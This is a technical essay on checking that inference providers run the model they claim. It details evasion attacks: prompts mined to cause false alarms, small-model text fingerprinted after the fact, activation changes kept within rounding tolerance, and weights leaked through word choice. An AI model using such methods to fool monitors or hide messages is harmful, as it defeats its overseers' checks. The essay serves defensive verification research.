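Karvonen and colleagues suggest a simpler method, in which the verifier makes a small deliberate change to one reference set-up, such as switching to an FP8 cache, and treats the resulting difference as the most it will tolerate. The verifier then doesn't have to test every GPU and library a provider might use. But it also has to accept an FP8 cache, along with anything else that causes a difference of similar size, even though a customer who paid for a bf16 cache might object.

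*IMMACULATE* (2026) instead uses an idealised full-precision run as its reference. Honest runs in ordinary precision should fall at a predictable distance from it, while a different model or aggressive quantization should fall further away. This reference doesn't depend on one particular GPU, but honest set-ups still vary just as much, so the verifier has to decide which distances to accept. *TAO* sets its limits at percentiles of measured honest error, which at least makes the intended false positive rate explicit. A limit at the 99.9th percentile of a score should reject about 0.1% of honest runs, as long as future runs resemble the ones used to set it.

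### Prompts that make an honest provider fail

That condition fails when someone chooses prompts to cause false alarms. Ong and colleagues call this possibility unstable prompt mining. A customer might do it to claim a refund, or a competitor to get an honest provider penalised.

Anyone with the model's weights can search for prompts whose activations differ most between two honest set-ups, without contacting the provider. They run many candidate prompts on both set-ups and keep those with the largest differences. Good candidates would cause large numbers to cancel in an early layer or, in a mixture-of-experts model, produce near-ties between experts.

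At the failure rate Prime Intellect reports for ordinary prompts, a customer searching blindly would need about 108,000 samples to find one failure. At 1,000 tokens per sample and a few dollars per million tokens, that would cost roughly a few hundred dollars for each set-up. A search targeting cancellations or near-ties should cost less. The customer could then send the failing prompt repeatedly, though not every attempt would fail the check, because the provider may generate a different answer each time and may be using different hardware. But a rate of nine failures per million ordinary answers offers no protection against a customer who sends only prompts selected to fail.

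If a scheme rejects an answer because of one bad block, an attacker only has to cause one bad block. An average of clipped scores over many answers is harder to shift because clipping limits the effect of any single unstable prompt. An attacker who supplies most of a provider's traffic could still shift the average, so the verifier should also check whether the failures come from one customer.

Before imposing a penalty, the verifier can replay the disputed text on two or three honest set-ups of its own. If those runs differ from each other by about as much as the provider's run differs from them, the text is unstable and the failure is not evidence of cheating. The replays add little computation overall because only rejected answers need them. A dishonest provider could cheat on unstable prompts if it learned to recognise them, so the verifier should count the answers it excuses.

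Choosing the prompts centrally avoids most of the problem, but a public service cannot do this because it has to accept whatever its customers write. In INTELLECT-2, a formula assigned problems to each machine based on the volunteer's address, the training step and the number of earlier submissions. Jaghouar and colleagues introduced this to stop volunteers from picking easy problems, but it also prevented outside customers from sending volunteers prompts designed to fail.

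## Text written by one model and fingerprinted by another

A provider can send a valid fingerprint for text that another model wrote. It has a small model write the answer, runs the model it claims to use once over the finished text in a prefill pass, and builds the fingerprint from those activations. The verifier replays the text through the claimed model and gets the same activations, apart from the noise that would also appear with an honest provider.

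Ong and colleagues acknowledge this gap in TOPLOC. Activation-DiFR and LOGIC share it because they also compare numbers that the claimed model computes for a given text. A match is evidence that the activations correspond to the text, but not that the model generated the text.

The false fingerprint may even match better than an honest provider's. An honest provider computes its activations during decode and the verifier computes them in prefill, which adds some noise. When the fingerprint is faked this way, both sides use prefill. A verifier could treat an unusually close match as a warning, but Karvonen and colleagues deliberately don't, because an honest provider may have the same hardware as the verifier.

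A provider could also return text that didn't come from a language model, such as a stored answer or a paid recommendation inserted into a response, and then fingerprint it. Prime Intellect says its original scheme could not detect arbitrary token sequences.

### What the trick saves

Suppose a provider claims to serve a 70B model and lets an 8B model write the answers. Take the GPU time for decoding one token with the 70B model as 1 unit, and assume that:

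- prefill is r times as fast as decode, with r between 3 and 5, the range that Karvonen and colleagues give;
- the 8B model takes 8/70 of the 70B model's time, or about 0.11 units per decoded token;
- the prompt is short enough to ignore, and running two models adds no other costs.

Each token of the answer then costs 0.11 + 1/r units.

| Prefill speed-up (r) | 8B model writes | 70B model prefills | Total | Saving |
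|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 55% |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 64% |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 69% |

If the provider didn't have to produce a fingerprint, it would save 89%. The fingerprint therefore makes cheating less profitable, but the provider still keeps well over half of the gain. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) estimate the prefill speed-up at 3 to 10 times. At 10 times, the provider would save 79%.

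Karvonen and colleagues see less of a problem, arguing that the forward pass accounts for the vast majority of the resources used in inference and that a dishonest provider must still run it in full, with all the computation and memory it requires. They are right about the arithmetic. At two operations per weight, an honest provider does about 140 billion operations per token and the dishonest one about 156 billion, or 11% more. But the dishonest provider still uses less GPU time, because prefill uses the GPU more efficiently than decode.

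The argument about memory is stronger, because the provider needs enough memory for both models. But it can put them on separate machines, and would need fewer machines for the large one.

Their argument is strongest for small savings. If the substitute costs a fraction s of what the claimed model costs, the trick saves money only if s is below 1 − 1/r, which is 67% at r = 3 and 80% at r = 5. A quantized copy that halved the cost would still save 17% to 30%. A provider that cut its costs by 10% with an FP8 cache would spend more than it saved if it also had to run the correct configuration over every answer. Fingerprints remove the profit from small changes, which are hard to detect in the text, but leave much of the profit from large ones, which text classifiers detect fairly well.

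Long prompts also reduce the gain, since both models have to read them. At r = 4, a 500-token prompt with a 1,000-token answer costs 1,125 units when served honestly and 504 with the trick, a saving of 55%. Summarising a 10,000-token document in 200 tokens costs 2,700 units when served honestly and 2,859 with the trick. On these assumptions, the provider loses money by using the trick once the prompt is more than about 22 times as long as the answer.

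Real savings could be much smaller. In Liu's test, a similar trick took 97% as long as actually serving the claimed model. But Liu's claimed models were small, which leaves less room for a substitute that needs much less compute.

An honest provider can also get a similar speed-up from speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them in one parallel pass, replacing any it rejects. Karvonen and colleagues put the speed-up at 2 to 3 times, with no change in the distribution of the output. The trick in the table, which is essentially speculative decoding without the rejections, gives 2.2 to 3.2 times. A provider that already uses speculative decoding well may therefore have little to gain from the trick. But this reasoning covers only providers that want to save money, not one that wants to insert an advertisement and will accept the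 cost of an extra prefill pass.

### The checks in INTELLECT-2

The INTELLECT-2 training run had to deal with this gap in practice, because strangers' computers generated its answers to mathematics and programming problems. Jaghouar and colleagues let anyone contribute, and a machine with four consumer RTX 3090s was enough. A trusted cluster then used the answers to train the model by reinforcement learning. Each round used 4,096 answers, 16 for each of 256 problems.

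Paying volunteers for valid batches gave them a reason to take shortcuts, so Jaghouar and colleagues combined TOPLOC with several other checks, each meant to catch a different shortcut or fault.

| Shortcut or fault | Check |
|---|---|
| Running the wrong weights | TOPLOC fingerprints for every answer |
| Writing with a small model and prefilling with the claimed one | The probabilities that the claimed model gives to the chosen tokens |
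| Stopping early | The answer must reach the maximum length or finish with an end-of-text token whose probability exceeds 0.1 |
| Picking easy problems or reusing old ones | A fixed formula assigns the problems, and the validator recomputes it |
| Reporting impossible rewards | Reported values must lie within set bounds |
| Sending unreadable files | The file must have the right format and load correctly |

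The second check uses the probability of each token the volunteer sent, which the validator already computes when it replays the text through the claimed model. If the claimed model generated the text, most of these probabilities are close to 1, and lower values are progressively rarer. If a smaller model generated it, a second cluster appears near 0, made up of tokens that the claimed model would hardly ever generate.

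This check should expose a crude substitute, but Jaghouar and colleagues give no error rates for it. A quantized copy of the claimed model would choose few very improbable tokens. A dishonest volunteer also sees the same probabilities during its own prefill pass, so it could discard the worst-looking answers before submitting the rest.

Early stopping is another form of the generation gap. If a volunteer cuts an answer short and adds an end-of-text token, the activations for the shortened text are still genuine. The 0.1 limit blocks endings to which the model gave a lower probability, but a volunteer could still stop at the first point where the probability was high enough. The rule also rejects some honest answers, because a model will sometimes generate an end-of-text token with a probability below 0.1.

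The bounds on reported values are a weaker safeguard, because a bounds check alone can't distinguish a false reward of 1 from a true one. Correct answers received a reward of 1 and incorrect answers 0, and the volunteers' own machines ran the model's programs.

A volunteer whose file failed the check was penalized and removed from the pool. The validators checked random subsets of the submissions, usually within a minute. In the run with shorter answers, collecting enough verified answers for a training batch took about 22 minutes after the new weights had gone out, so checking accounted for little of the wait.

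A more basic weakness of checks on token probabilities is that many different texts have acceptable statistics. Karvonen and colleagues demonstrated this with cross-entropy, the average of the negative logarithm of each chosen token's probability. Quantization tends to raise it. They lowered the sampling temperature, which makes a model choose likely tokens more often, until the average for a quantized Llama 3.1 8B matched that of the unquantized model. For 4-bit weights, this took a temperature of 0.89 instead of 1. Detectors based on cross-entropy then did little better than chance. INTELLECT-2's check uses the shape of the distribution rather than its average, so it might resist this adjustment, but a provider could tune its output to pass that check as well.

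### Fixing the random choices in advance

Token-DiFR closes most of this gap by having the provider and verifier share a random seed, so the verifier can work out which token the claimed model should have picked at each position.

The method relies on a common way of sampling called the Gumbel-max trick. The model gives each token i in its vocabulary a score ℓᵢ, called a logit. The sampler draws a random number gᵢ for each token, multiplies it by the temperature T, adds it to the logit and picks the token with the highest total:

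chosen token = the i with the largest ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

Each gᵢ equals −ln(−ln u), where u is a random number between 0 and 1. With this noise, called Gumbel noise, each token's chance of being chosen equals its ordinary probability. Once the seed fixes the noise, the choice depends only on the logits.

To check a token, the verifier replays the text, adds the same noise to its own logits and finds the token with the highest total. The checked token's score is the gap between that highest total and the total of the token the provider sent, so it is 0 if the two tokens are the same.

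For example, suppose the text so far is "Tomorrow will be", the temperature is 1 and the vocabulary has only three tokens.

| Token | Verifier's logit | Noise from the seed | Total | Gap if the provider sent this token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sunny | 2.02 | 0.10 | 2.12 | 0.27 |
| cold | 1.49 | 0.90 | 2.39 | 0 |
| wet | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 1.78 |

An honest provider on another GPU might compute logits of 2.00, 1.50 and 0.20. Its totals are 2.10, 2.40 and 0.60, so it also picks "cold". A smaller model with logits of 2.60, 1.40 and 0.30 gets totals of 2.70, 2.30 and 0.70, so it picks "sunny", which gives a gap of 0.27. Without the seed, the choice of "sunny" would not look suspicious, because it is the most likely token, with a probability of about 57%.

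Honest runs disagree when two totals are nearly equal. If the noise for "cold" were 0.61, the honest provider's totals for "sunny" and "cold" would be 2.10 and 2.11, and the verifier's would be 2.12 and 2.10. The provider would pick "cold" and the verifier would pick "sunny", but the gap between the verifier's totals would be only 0.02.

Many samplers also exclude unlikely tokens before they choose. If the provider sends a token that the verifier's sampler excludes, the gap is infinite, so Karvonen and colleagues cap it before averaging.

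With the seed fixed, a provider can no longer pass the check by running the claimed model over a small model's text. Doing so would show where the small model's tokens differ from those the claimed model would have chosen, but correcting one token changes the context for everything after it. The provider would have to correct the first error, let the small model continue from there and check again. This amounts to speculative decoding, so the customer would receive the text that the claimed model would have written.

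### How many tokens it takes

Karvonen and colleagues report that more than 98% of tokens match between an honest provider and the verifier, and that where they differ, usually only two or three tokens were possible. But substitutions lower the match rate only a little. For Llama 3.1 8B, about 99% of tokens matched in an honest run on a different type of GPU, 97% with an FP8 cache and 92% with 4-bit weights. Even with the wrong seed, 76% matched, because one token is often so likely that the seed rarely changes the choice.

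The verifier therefore has to average over many tokens. The table below gives the AUC with false positives limited to 1% for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

| Tokens | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | FP8 cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.792 | 0.537 | 0.499 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.977 | 0.587 | 0.498 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.718 | 0.498 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.930 | 0.498 |
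| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.498 |

The headline result, that Token-DiFR detects 4-bit weights within 300 tokens with an AUC above 0.999, uses the ordinary AUC (0.9993). On the stricter measure, Token-DiFR needs between 300 and 1,000 tokens. Activation-DiFR needs only a handful of tokens, but it can't detect text from another source.

These tests did not include cases where a small model was substituted for a large one. That substitution should be easier to detect than 4-bit weights, because a different model's output usually differs from the claimed model's more often than a quantized copy's does.

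Token-DiFR can also detect faults in the sampler, which activation fingerprints miss. Karvonen and colleagues cite a bug at Anthropic that for weeks stopped the service from choosing the most likely tokens, so Claude sometimes produced Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English prompts. Because the fault was in the sampler, a fingerprint of the last hidden layer could still have matched perfectly.

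An ordinary average can miss rare faults. In one test, the sampler picked one of the top two tokens at random 1% of the time, ignoring the logits. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the ordinary average could not separate this fault from the noise in honest runs. When Karvonen and colleagues set every score below the 99.99th percentile to zero before averaging, they detected the fault perfectly with 10,000 tokens. A verifier checking for inserted advertisements should likewise look for short runs of large gaps, which an average over a long answer could hide.

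Seed-based checks also make it harder to hide messages in a model's output. An intruder who controls a server could leak the model's weights by encoding them in the choice of words, but few choices pass the check at each position. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, Rinberg and colleagues estimate that their version of the check limits such leaks to less than 0.5% of the information in the output. If a server sent out 1 terabyte a day, stealing a 1-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

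### What the seed check requires

The verifier needs to know the seed and the exact sampling procedure. vLLM lets a customer set a seed for each request, and its sampling code is public. Other services would have to offer the same option and disclose how they generate the noise. The customer or verifier should choose the seed, because a provider that chose it after seeing the prompt could generate many genuine answers and send the one it liked best.

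At temperature 0 the noise term disappears, so anyone with the weights can check a provider without a seed. Karvonen and colleagues audited five public services this way, using about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's scores fell between those of a bf16 model and one with an FP8 cache, which fits the near-bf16 service it advertised. SiliconFlow's scores were close to those of the FP8 model it advertised. But a dishonest provider could serve the correct model only at temperature 0 and use a cheaper one at other temperatures.

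Different samplers need different checks. The Hugging Face library uses a single random number to select a token from the cumulative probabilities. Karvonen and colleagues give a separate score for this method. For samplers that are hard to analyse, they suggest adding small random errors to the verifier's logits, running the sampler about 1,000 times and counting how often it picks the provider's token. Song includes a keyed sampling rule in what the provider proves in zero knowledge.

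Speculative decoding complicates the check because a token can arise in three ways. The large model can accept a token drafted by a smaller model, reject one and draw a replacement, or add an extra token after accepting the whole draft. The provider would have to record which one happened at each position, and the verifier would have to run both models. Karvonen and colleagues outlined a procedure for one version of speculative decoding but did not test it. Because the provider would supply the records, the verifier would also need to consider whether false records could make a wrong token look acceptable.

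Mixture-of-experts models are harder to check because the provider's and verifier's results differ more even when the provider is honest. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, only 97% of tokens matched when an honest provider used an A100 and the verifier an H200. Because of this, detection in the table's temperature column was no better than chance even at 10,000 tokens. When provider and verifier used the same GPU type, software and parallel set-up, a few thousand tokens were enough for detection.

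Even when Token-DiFR works well, it often checks a batch of answers rather than a single one. Karvonen and colleagues recommend 5,000 to 10,000 tokens for most purposes, or five to ten answers of 1,000 tokens each. For critical uses, they suggest also running Activation-DiFR to check the forward pass in detail, while Token-DiFR checks the choice of tokens.

### Later deployments

Prime Intellect adopted reproducible Gumbel noise in SYNTHETIC-2, the volunteer run that followed INTELLECT-2 in mid-2025. Its second version of TOPLOC uses the noise to estimate which tokens the model should have sampled. When Prime Intellect announced the results that July, it had not yet published the paper on this part of the method. The company reported a false positive rate for the run, but not how often the sampling check catches text from another model.

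Another network, grail, pays independent "miners" to generate answers for reinforcement learning. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes grail's proof, which takes the 32 largest values in each token's hidden vector, rounds them on a logarithmic scale and compresses them into a 4-byte sketch, about half of what TOPLOC sends per token. The paper puts the security at about 148 bits, which must come from several tokens together because 4 bytes hold only 32 bits. That figure measures how hard the sketches are to forge and doesn't rule out a miner running the correct model over text from elsewhere.

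Miners on this network are paid for volume, so they have a strong incentive to work fast. According to Templar Research's *grail-v0*, the standard software on one A100 produces about 128 answers in each time window, while the top miner produces more than 7,000. Templar Research attributes the difference to multiple GPUs and custom optimisations. The same incentive makes it more tempting to write the answers with a small model, which the sketches alone would not reveal.

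The commercial service engy, which serves open models from consumer GPUs through the cryptocurrency network Bittensor, also attaches a TOPLOC fingerprint to every response and advertises that customers get the model they pay for. It is adding random audits in which the miner (the GPU operator) reveals values it committed to earlier, and an auditor recomputes selected matrix multiplications with the published weights. These audits would make it harder to fake the computation, but a miner that ran the right model over text written by a cheaper one would still pass, because it would have done that computation correctly.

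## Deviations small enough to pass as numerical noise

A verifier that accepts honest rounding errors will also accept deliberate changes of the same size. A provider could save money by running a cheaper computation whose activations stay within the verifier's limits, or could alter the answer by making small changes to the activations.

With TOPLOC alone, a provider can alter an answer without using the allowance for numerical noise, because it can run the claimed model over any text afterwards and fingerprint the resulting activations. The allowance matters more if the verifier also checks that the answer follows from the activations, or if the provider wants to skip the extra prefill pass.

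### What TOPLOC's limits leave free

As described earlier, Ong and colleagues allow bf16 runs up to 38 wrong exponents out of 128, a mean mantissa difference of 10 steps and a median of 8. For a value with mantissa m, an error of 10 steps is a relative error of

10 / (128 + m)

Ten mantissa steps change a bf16 number by 7.8% when its mantissa m is 0 and by 3.9% when m is 127. The number 3, for example, has a mantissa of 64, and ten steps take it to about 3.16, an error of 5.2%. A single rounding moves a number by at most half a step, so the average error can be 20 times the largest error from a single rounding.

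The mantissa limits apply to the mean and median differences, so they don't cap individual ones. With 90 matching exponents, the differences can total 900 steps, so seven values could each be off by 127 steps (the difference between 1 and 1.99) if the other 83 were exact. The 38 values with wrong exponents can be any size. The procedure also ignores signs, so reversing all 128 signs in a fingerprint wouldn't make it fail.

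The limits for fp32 models are much tighter. Ong and colleagues allow 8 wrong exponents and a mean difference of 256 steps. Since there are 8,388,608 steps between one power of two and the next, that mean difference is a relative error of at most 0.003%, which is 1/2,560 of what they allow in bf16. A verifier can't get this precision by using fp32 only on its own side. In their tests, every bf16 run failed the fp32 limits, with mean differences of at least 27,892 steps.

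If a provider used the whole bf16 allowance on every answer, a verifier that tracked averages would soon notice. The allowance is more useful to a provider that alters only a few chosen answers.

Some ordinary cost-cutting already produces deviations close to numerical noise. In preliminary experiments, Ong and colleagues could distinguish FP8 inference from bf16 only by a small margin. They expect the distinction to be reliable only when both sides use the same hardware and attention kernel. They also suggest using the verifier's own run to predict how unstable each answer is and setting the limits accordingly, which would leave less room for deviations on stable answers.

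### Why a deliberate change does more than noise

A provider that chooses the direction of a change to the activations can affect the answer far more than rounding errors of the same total size. The model scores each token i by taking the dot product of the last hidden vector a with that token's output weights wᵢ. The gap between the scores of tokens i and j is (wᵢ − wⱼ) · a, and adding a small vector δ to a changes the gap by (wᵢ − wⱼ) · δ.

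If δ points along wᵢ − wⱼ, the gap moves by ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ × ‖δ‖. A δ of the same length in a random direction typically moves it by about 1/√D as much, where D is the number of elements, because most of the contributions cancel. For Llama 3.1 8B, √D is 64, so a change deliberately pointed along wᵢ − wⱼ moves the gap 64 times as far as a typical random one of the same length.

Suppose numerical noise in the activations usually shifts the gap between two tokens' logits by 0.1, which changes their relative odds by about 10%. A deliberate change equal in length to that noise could shift the gap by 6.4, which changes the odds by a factor of about 600. The 64-fold difference between these shifts is only a guide, because real rounding errors don't spread evenly over all directions. But a verifier that measures only the length of the difference in activations can't tell the two cases apart.

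### When the provider knows the hash

The guarantee for a locality-sensitive hash doesn't hold against someone who knows which function was drawn, because they can look for inputs that match under that function.

In the earlier example, a hash reads 20 randomly chosen positions in a 100-bit string. If someone flips 80 bits without knowing the positions, the chance that the hash stays the same is 0.2²⁰, or about 1 in 100 trillion. Someone who knows the positions can always keep the hash the same by flipping 80 bits that it doesn't read.

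Activation-DiFR's projection has the same weakness. It reduces each token's 4,096 activation elements to 8 numbers, so the activations can change in 4,088 independent directions without changing any of those numbers. TOPLOC uses no randomness, so the provider always knows that the method checks only the largest values. These weaknesses don't amount to a working attack, because a provider that wants to save money still has to find a cheaper computation whose errors don't affect what the check measures.

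Keeping the random choice secret restores the guarantee. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) does this for a trusted processor that hands attention calculations to an untrusted GPU. When the GPU returns a matrix C as the product of A and B, the processor multiplies by a secret random vector w and compares A(Bw) with Cw. This takes far less work than computing AB. The processor accepts differences up to a tolerance ε, which the paper sets at twice the largest difference in honest runs.

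Let σ be the length of the largest row of errors in C. If the numbers in w come from a standard normal distribution, a wrong result passes one test with probability at most 2Φ(ε/σ) − 1, where Φ is that distribution's cumulative distribution function. Repeating the test with independent vectors multiplies the probabilities.

| Size of the error (σ) | Chance of passing one test, at most | Chance of passing ten tests, at most |
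|---|---|---|
| 10 times the tolerance | 8% | 1 in 100 billion |
| equal to the tolerance | 68% | 2% |
| one third of the tolerance | 99.7% | 97% |

Secrecy removes the blind spots, but errors well below the tolerance still pass. Chen and colleagues also tested the checks by changing randomly chosen entries by 1% of their value, or by 0.01 if the entry was smaller than 1. Each check caught every fault in its 1,000 trials and rejected no clean runs. But these faults were random, and a provider trying to stay within the tolerance would choose its changes more carefully.

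Activation-DiFR can't keep its projection secret from the provider. Schemes with commitments get a benefit similar to secrecy by waiting until the provider has committed before choosing which positions to open.

### Changing an answer within bf16 noise

Ong and colleagues did not test TOPLOC against a provider that deliberately keeps its deviations just within the limits, so the evidence here comes from related schemes. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct measurements. Its scheme, AFTUNE, divides a model into blocks of consecutive layers. The provider commits to the activations at the boundaries between blocks, and a trusted processor later recomputes some of the blocks. The processor accepts a block if the relative error is below a limit. This error is the length of the difference between the recomputed and recorded vectors, divided by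 the length of the recorded vector.

Jin and colleagues assumed a provider that can calculate exactly how changes at the boundaries affect the output. They measured the smallest changes that would alter the predictions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-14B and two image models. In bf16, many of these changes were no larger than honest recomputation errors, or only slightly larger. A limit loose enough to accept honest runs would therefore also accept the attack. The smallest changes were mostly in the later layers.

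In fp32, honest errors were three to four orders of magnitude smaller, so even the smallest successful change was far larger than the noise in every configuration. Jin and colleagues therefore treat fp32 as the minimum precision for checking inference. They point out that ordinary GPUs support it. However, it roughly doubles memory use and running time compared with bf16.

They also argue that the bf16 attack would be hard to carry out in a live service, because the provider has to solve an optimisation problem for each request by working backwards through the model while the customer expects an immediate answer. They call this a practical mitigation, not a security guarantee. The argument is reasonable for chat but weaker for overnight batch jobs or for prompts that the provider can prepare for in advance. It also assumes that the provider attacks many requests, but a provider that wants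 to change a single valuable answer might accept a delay. The attack takes more computation than honest service, so it would appeal to a saboteur but not to a provider trying to save money.

Lasting changes to the weights were much easier to detect. Jin and colleagues applied two published backdoor attacks, which make a model misbehave when a particular trigger or topic appears, to four layers of Llama 3.1 8B. The outputs of the altered blocks differed from the genuine ones by far more than rounding could explain. The weakness they found in bf16 therefore applies to changes tailored to a single answer.

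It is unclear how far this result applies to TOPLOC. In AFTUNE, errors from honest computation grew with the number of layers in a block. TOPLOC's verifier replays all the layers at once, so it has to allow for the noise of the whole model. But TOPLOC compares a few large values, while AFTUNE measures the whole vector, so their tolerances are not directly comparable.

### A separate limit for each operator

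Checking smaller pieces of the computation can shrink the allowance. *TAO* sets limits for each operator, a single step such as a matrix multiplication or a softmax. The models in its tests have between 1,000 and 5,000 operators. Each check starts from inputs that both sides accept, so it only has to allow for the rounding in that step.

*TAO* uses two kinds of limit. The theoretical kind comes from the rules of floating-point arithmetic. If a computer adds n numbers in sequence, the error in the total is at most

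γ × (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|), where γ = ku / (1 − ku) and k = n − 1

and u is the largest relative error from one rounding, which is 2⁻²⁴ in fp32. For 4,096 numbers, γ is about 0.024%. This worst case requires every rounding error to push the same way. If the errors are independent and average zero, they partly cancel, and γ can be about 4u√k, or 0.0015%, with at least 99.93% confidence.

The second kind of limit comes from measurement. The researchers ran each model on 50 inputs and compared the results across four types of GPU. For every operator, they recorded the whole distribution of differences, including the median, the 90th percentile and the maximum. The limit at each percentile is three times the largest value they measured. A provider therefore can't hide a change by spreading it thinly over all the elements, which would raise the median, or by concentrating it in one element, which would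 raise the maximum. For the two transformer models, the measured errors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical limits.

Checking thousands of operators for every answer would be expensive, so *TAO* does it only when someone objects:

1. The provider commits to the model, the input and the output. If nobody objects within a set time, the answer stands.
2. A challenger reruns the model and opens a dispute if the output differs by more than the measured limits.
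3. The provider splits the computation into consecutive parts and commits to the inputs and outputs of each.
4. The challenger recomputes the parts and names the first one whose outputs exceed the limits. The provider then splits that part in the same way.
5. When only one operator is left, the two sides agree on its inputs. A check against the theoretical limit can settle the dispute. If the error is within that limit, a small committee reruns the operator and votes using the tighter measured limits.

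A dispute over Qwen3-8B took 13 rounds with two parts per round. The committee reruns only one operator, but the procedure relies on most committee members being honest.

The researchers then tested a provider that knew the weights, the input, the limits and the dispute rules. It could alter the activations at any operator, and it tried to make the model predict a particular wrong token or class. The table shows how often it succeeded without exceeding the limits. The ranges cover five groups of targets, from those with scores closest to that of the model's own choice to those furthest away.

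| Model | Measured limits | Theoretical limits, errors partly cancel | Theoretical limits, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large (text classifier) | 0% | 0% | 14.6–58.6% |
| ResNet-152 (image classifier) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0.6–2.4% | 6.4–12.6% |

No attack succeeded under the measured limits, even when the researchers loosened them threefold. They made 1,250 attempts under these limits. If the attempts were independent, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.24% of such attacks work.

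However, most of the targets were hard to reach. For Qwen3-8B, the reported averages imply that even the closest group of target tokens trailed the model's choice by about 18 logits, making them tens of millions of times less likely. The failed attacks still narrowed the gap by about 0.8 logits on average, or about 2 with the looser limits. A shift of 0.8 logits can reverse the order of two tokens with probabilities of 60% and 30%. So the 0% success rate is good evidence that a provider can't force arbitrary words into an answer, but a provider could probably still choose between two plausible ones.

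*TAO* suggests settling near-ties with a rule agreed in advance, such as taking the first token in alphabetical order. The rule is meant to make honest runs agree, but it would also stop a dishonest provider from choosing the token if it covered every gap between token scores that the provider could close while staying within the limits.

All of these tests used fp32. A single rounding in bf16 can cause a relative error 65,536 times as large, so the limits would have to be much looser for any operator that stores its result in bf16. Each new type of GPU or software library may also need new measurements before honest providers can use it safely.

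### Inventing the whole trace

Anchuri and colleagues, whose verifier follows random paths back through the network, tried to forge activations from scratch. Their adversary knows the correct weights and can commit to any numbers, but it must reach a false output while keeping every calculation on the sampled path consistent with those weights. They used three approaches and evaluated millions of paths, and none of the forged traces passed.

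In one of these attacks, the adversary took a language model's genuine output, swapped the scores of the most and least likely tokens, and then adjusted the earlier activations to fit. Every attempt left a measurable discrepancy, the smallest being 0.031. Neighbouring bf16 values between 4 and 8 are 0.03125 apart, so for an activation of that size, the smallest discrepancy would be about one rounding step. Whether a verifier would detect it depends on how large the activations were and how much noise the verifier allowed for.

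Swapping the most and least likely tokens is about the largest change possible to a prediction. Swapping two nearly tied tokens should require much smaller adjustments, but Anchuri and colleagues did not test that in this attack. They say that stronger attacks may exist.

These failed attacks don't contradict the result of Jin and colleagues, who looked for the smallest change that would alter a prediction at all and included bf16 in their tests. Anchuri and colleagues demanded an extreme output, and the attacks on *TAO* mostly aimed at very unlikely tokens and used fp32. The results suggest that in bf16 a determined provider can change a close decision without detection, but there is no sign that the provider can make the model produce any output it wants.

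### Imitating the last layer

A provider trying to save money might serve a cheaper model whose last hidden vectors pass for those of the claimed model. Ong and colleagues mention that the provider could make one by pruning some of the claimed model's middle layers or by training a smaller model to mimic its activations. They tested neither method, so this attack on TOPLOC remains a conjecture.

A cheaper model that could produce acceptable fingerprints itself would save the provider more than the prefill trick. On the earlier assumptions, an 8B model that could do this for a 70B model would save 89% of the cost instead of 64%. Removing one layer in ten would save roughly 10%, which is too little to cover a prefill pass but still worthwhile if the pruned model can make its own fingerprints. The provider also has everything it needs for training, since it holds the genuine weights and can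 generate as many examples as it wants.

Ong and colleagues think the attack is unlikely to work. If a small model could reliably reproduce the large model's last hidden vectors, it would perform just as well, because the output layer computes the token scores from those vectors. Small models usually perform worse, so they probably can't reproduce the vectors reliably. Ong and colleagues see an exception when the large model is undertrained, since a smaller one might then match it.

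This argument holds for exact copies, but TOPLOC doesn't require an exact match. An imitator has to match the exponents of 90 values per block of 32 tokens, less than 0.1% of the values in a block from Llama 3.1 8B, and keep the mantissas roughly right. It could get most of the other values wrong and write noticeably worse text, so a gap in performance doesn't prove that its fingerprints would fail the check.

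TOPLOC's success at telling models apart is also weak evidence here, even though some of those models, such as Llama 3.1 8B and INTELLECT-1, have similar architectures. There is no reason to expect two separately trained models to have large values in the same places, even if their abilities are similar. A model trained to copy the original model's vectors would learn where its large values are, and a pruned version of the original would already share many of those places because its remaining layers still write to the same residual stream.

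In the tests of related schemes described earlier, adapters could fool SVIP, but every imitator failed against the autoencoder scheme. Neither result shows how an imitator would do against TOPLOC's limits, because SVIP judges the vectors with a trained network and the autoencoder scheme compares features.

An imitator would also have to be very consistent. If each of the 33 fingerprints for a prompt and a 1,000-token answer had an independent 99% chance of passing, 28% of checked answers would still have at least one failure. The provider could check its fingerprints before sending them, but only by running the claimed model, which it wanted to avoid.

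A verifier can make imitation harder by testing more of the vector. Activation-DiFR's numbers depend on all 4,096 elements, so an imitator that matched only the largest ones would probably fail. A seed-based check of the tokens would also help, because the token scores depend on the whole vector too.

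## Recomputing inference bit for bit

A verifier needs a tolerance only if it can't repeat the provider's arithmetic exactly. Cankaya argues that it usually can. GPU rounding follows fixed rules, so a verifier that knows enough about how the provider ran the model can reproduce the same bits. Any difference then counts against the provider, including changes small enough to pass as noise under TOPLOC or Activation-DiFR.

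### Random results and results that only vary

Most differences between honest runs are repeatable, because the same settings give the same order of additions. The exception is atomic additions, in which parallel workers add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. That order can change from run to run depending, for example, on which workers are waiting for data.

Cankaya got bit-identical results from unmodified copies of vLLM and the Hugging Face library, with no determinism settings switched on. The models came from the Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM families, in formats from bf16 down to 4-bit integers. The hardware, software, batch size, weight format and tensor-parallel set-up all had to match.

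A few integer-quantized models still gave different results between runs because of their kernels. Repeated runs of one version of Qwen3-8B matched when vLLM used its Marlin kernel but not when it used a fallback kernel, whose source code contains atomic additions. Kimi-K2-Thinking's results also varied, which Cankaya traced to the step that converts its 4-bit weights back to floating-point numbers.

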